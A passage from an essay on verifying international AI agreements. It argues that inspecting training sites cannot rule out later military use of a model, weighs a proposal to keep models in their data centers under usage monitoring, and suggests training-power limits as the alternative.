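Inspecting the training site can't answer this objection because there may be nothing military there. The company may not have decided who its customers will be, and it can later copy the finished model to a military data center. Scher and Thiergart suggest preventing a model from leaving its data center and closely monitoring how people use it there. That could reveal military use, but it would require a company to give up selling copies and a government to let outsiders monitor one of its most valuable technologies. Without these controls, the rival would need a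 limit on how powerful a model anyone could train, including at civilian sites.
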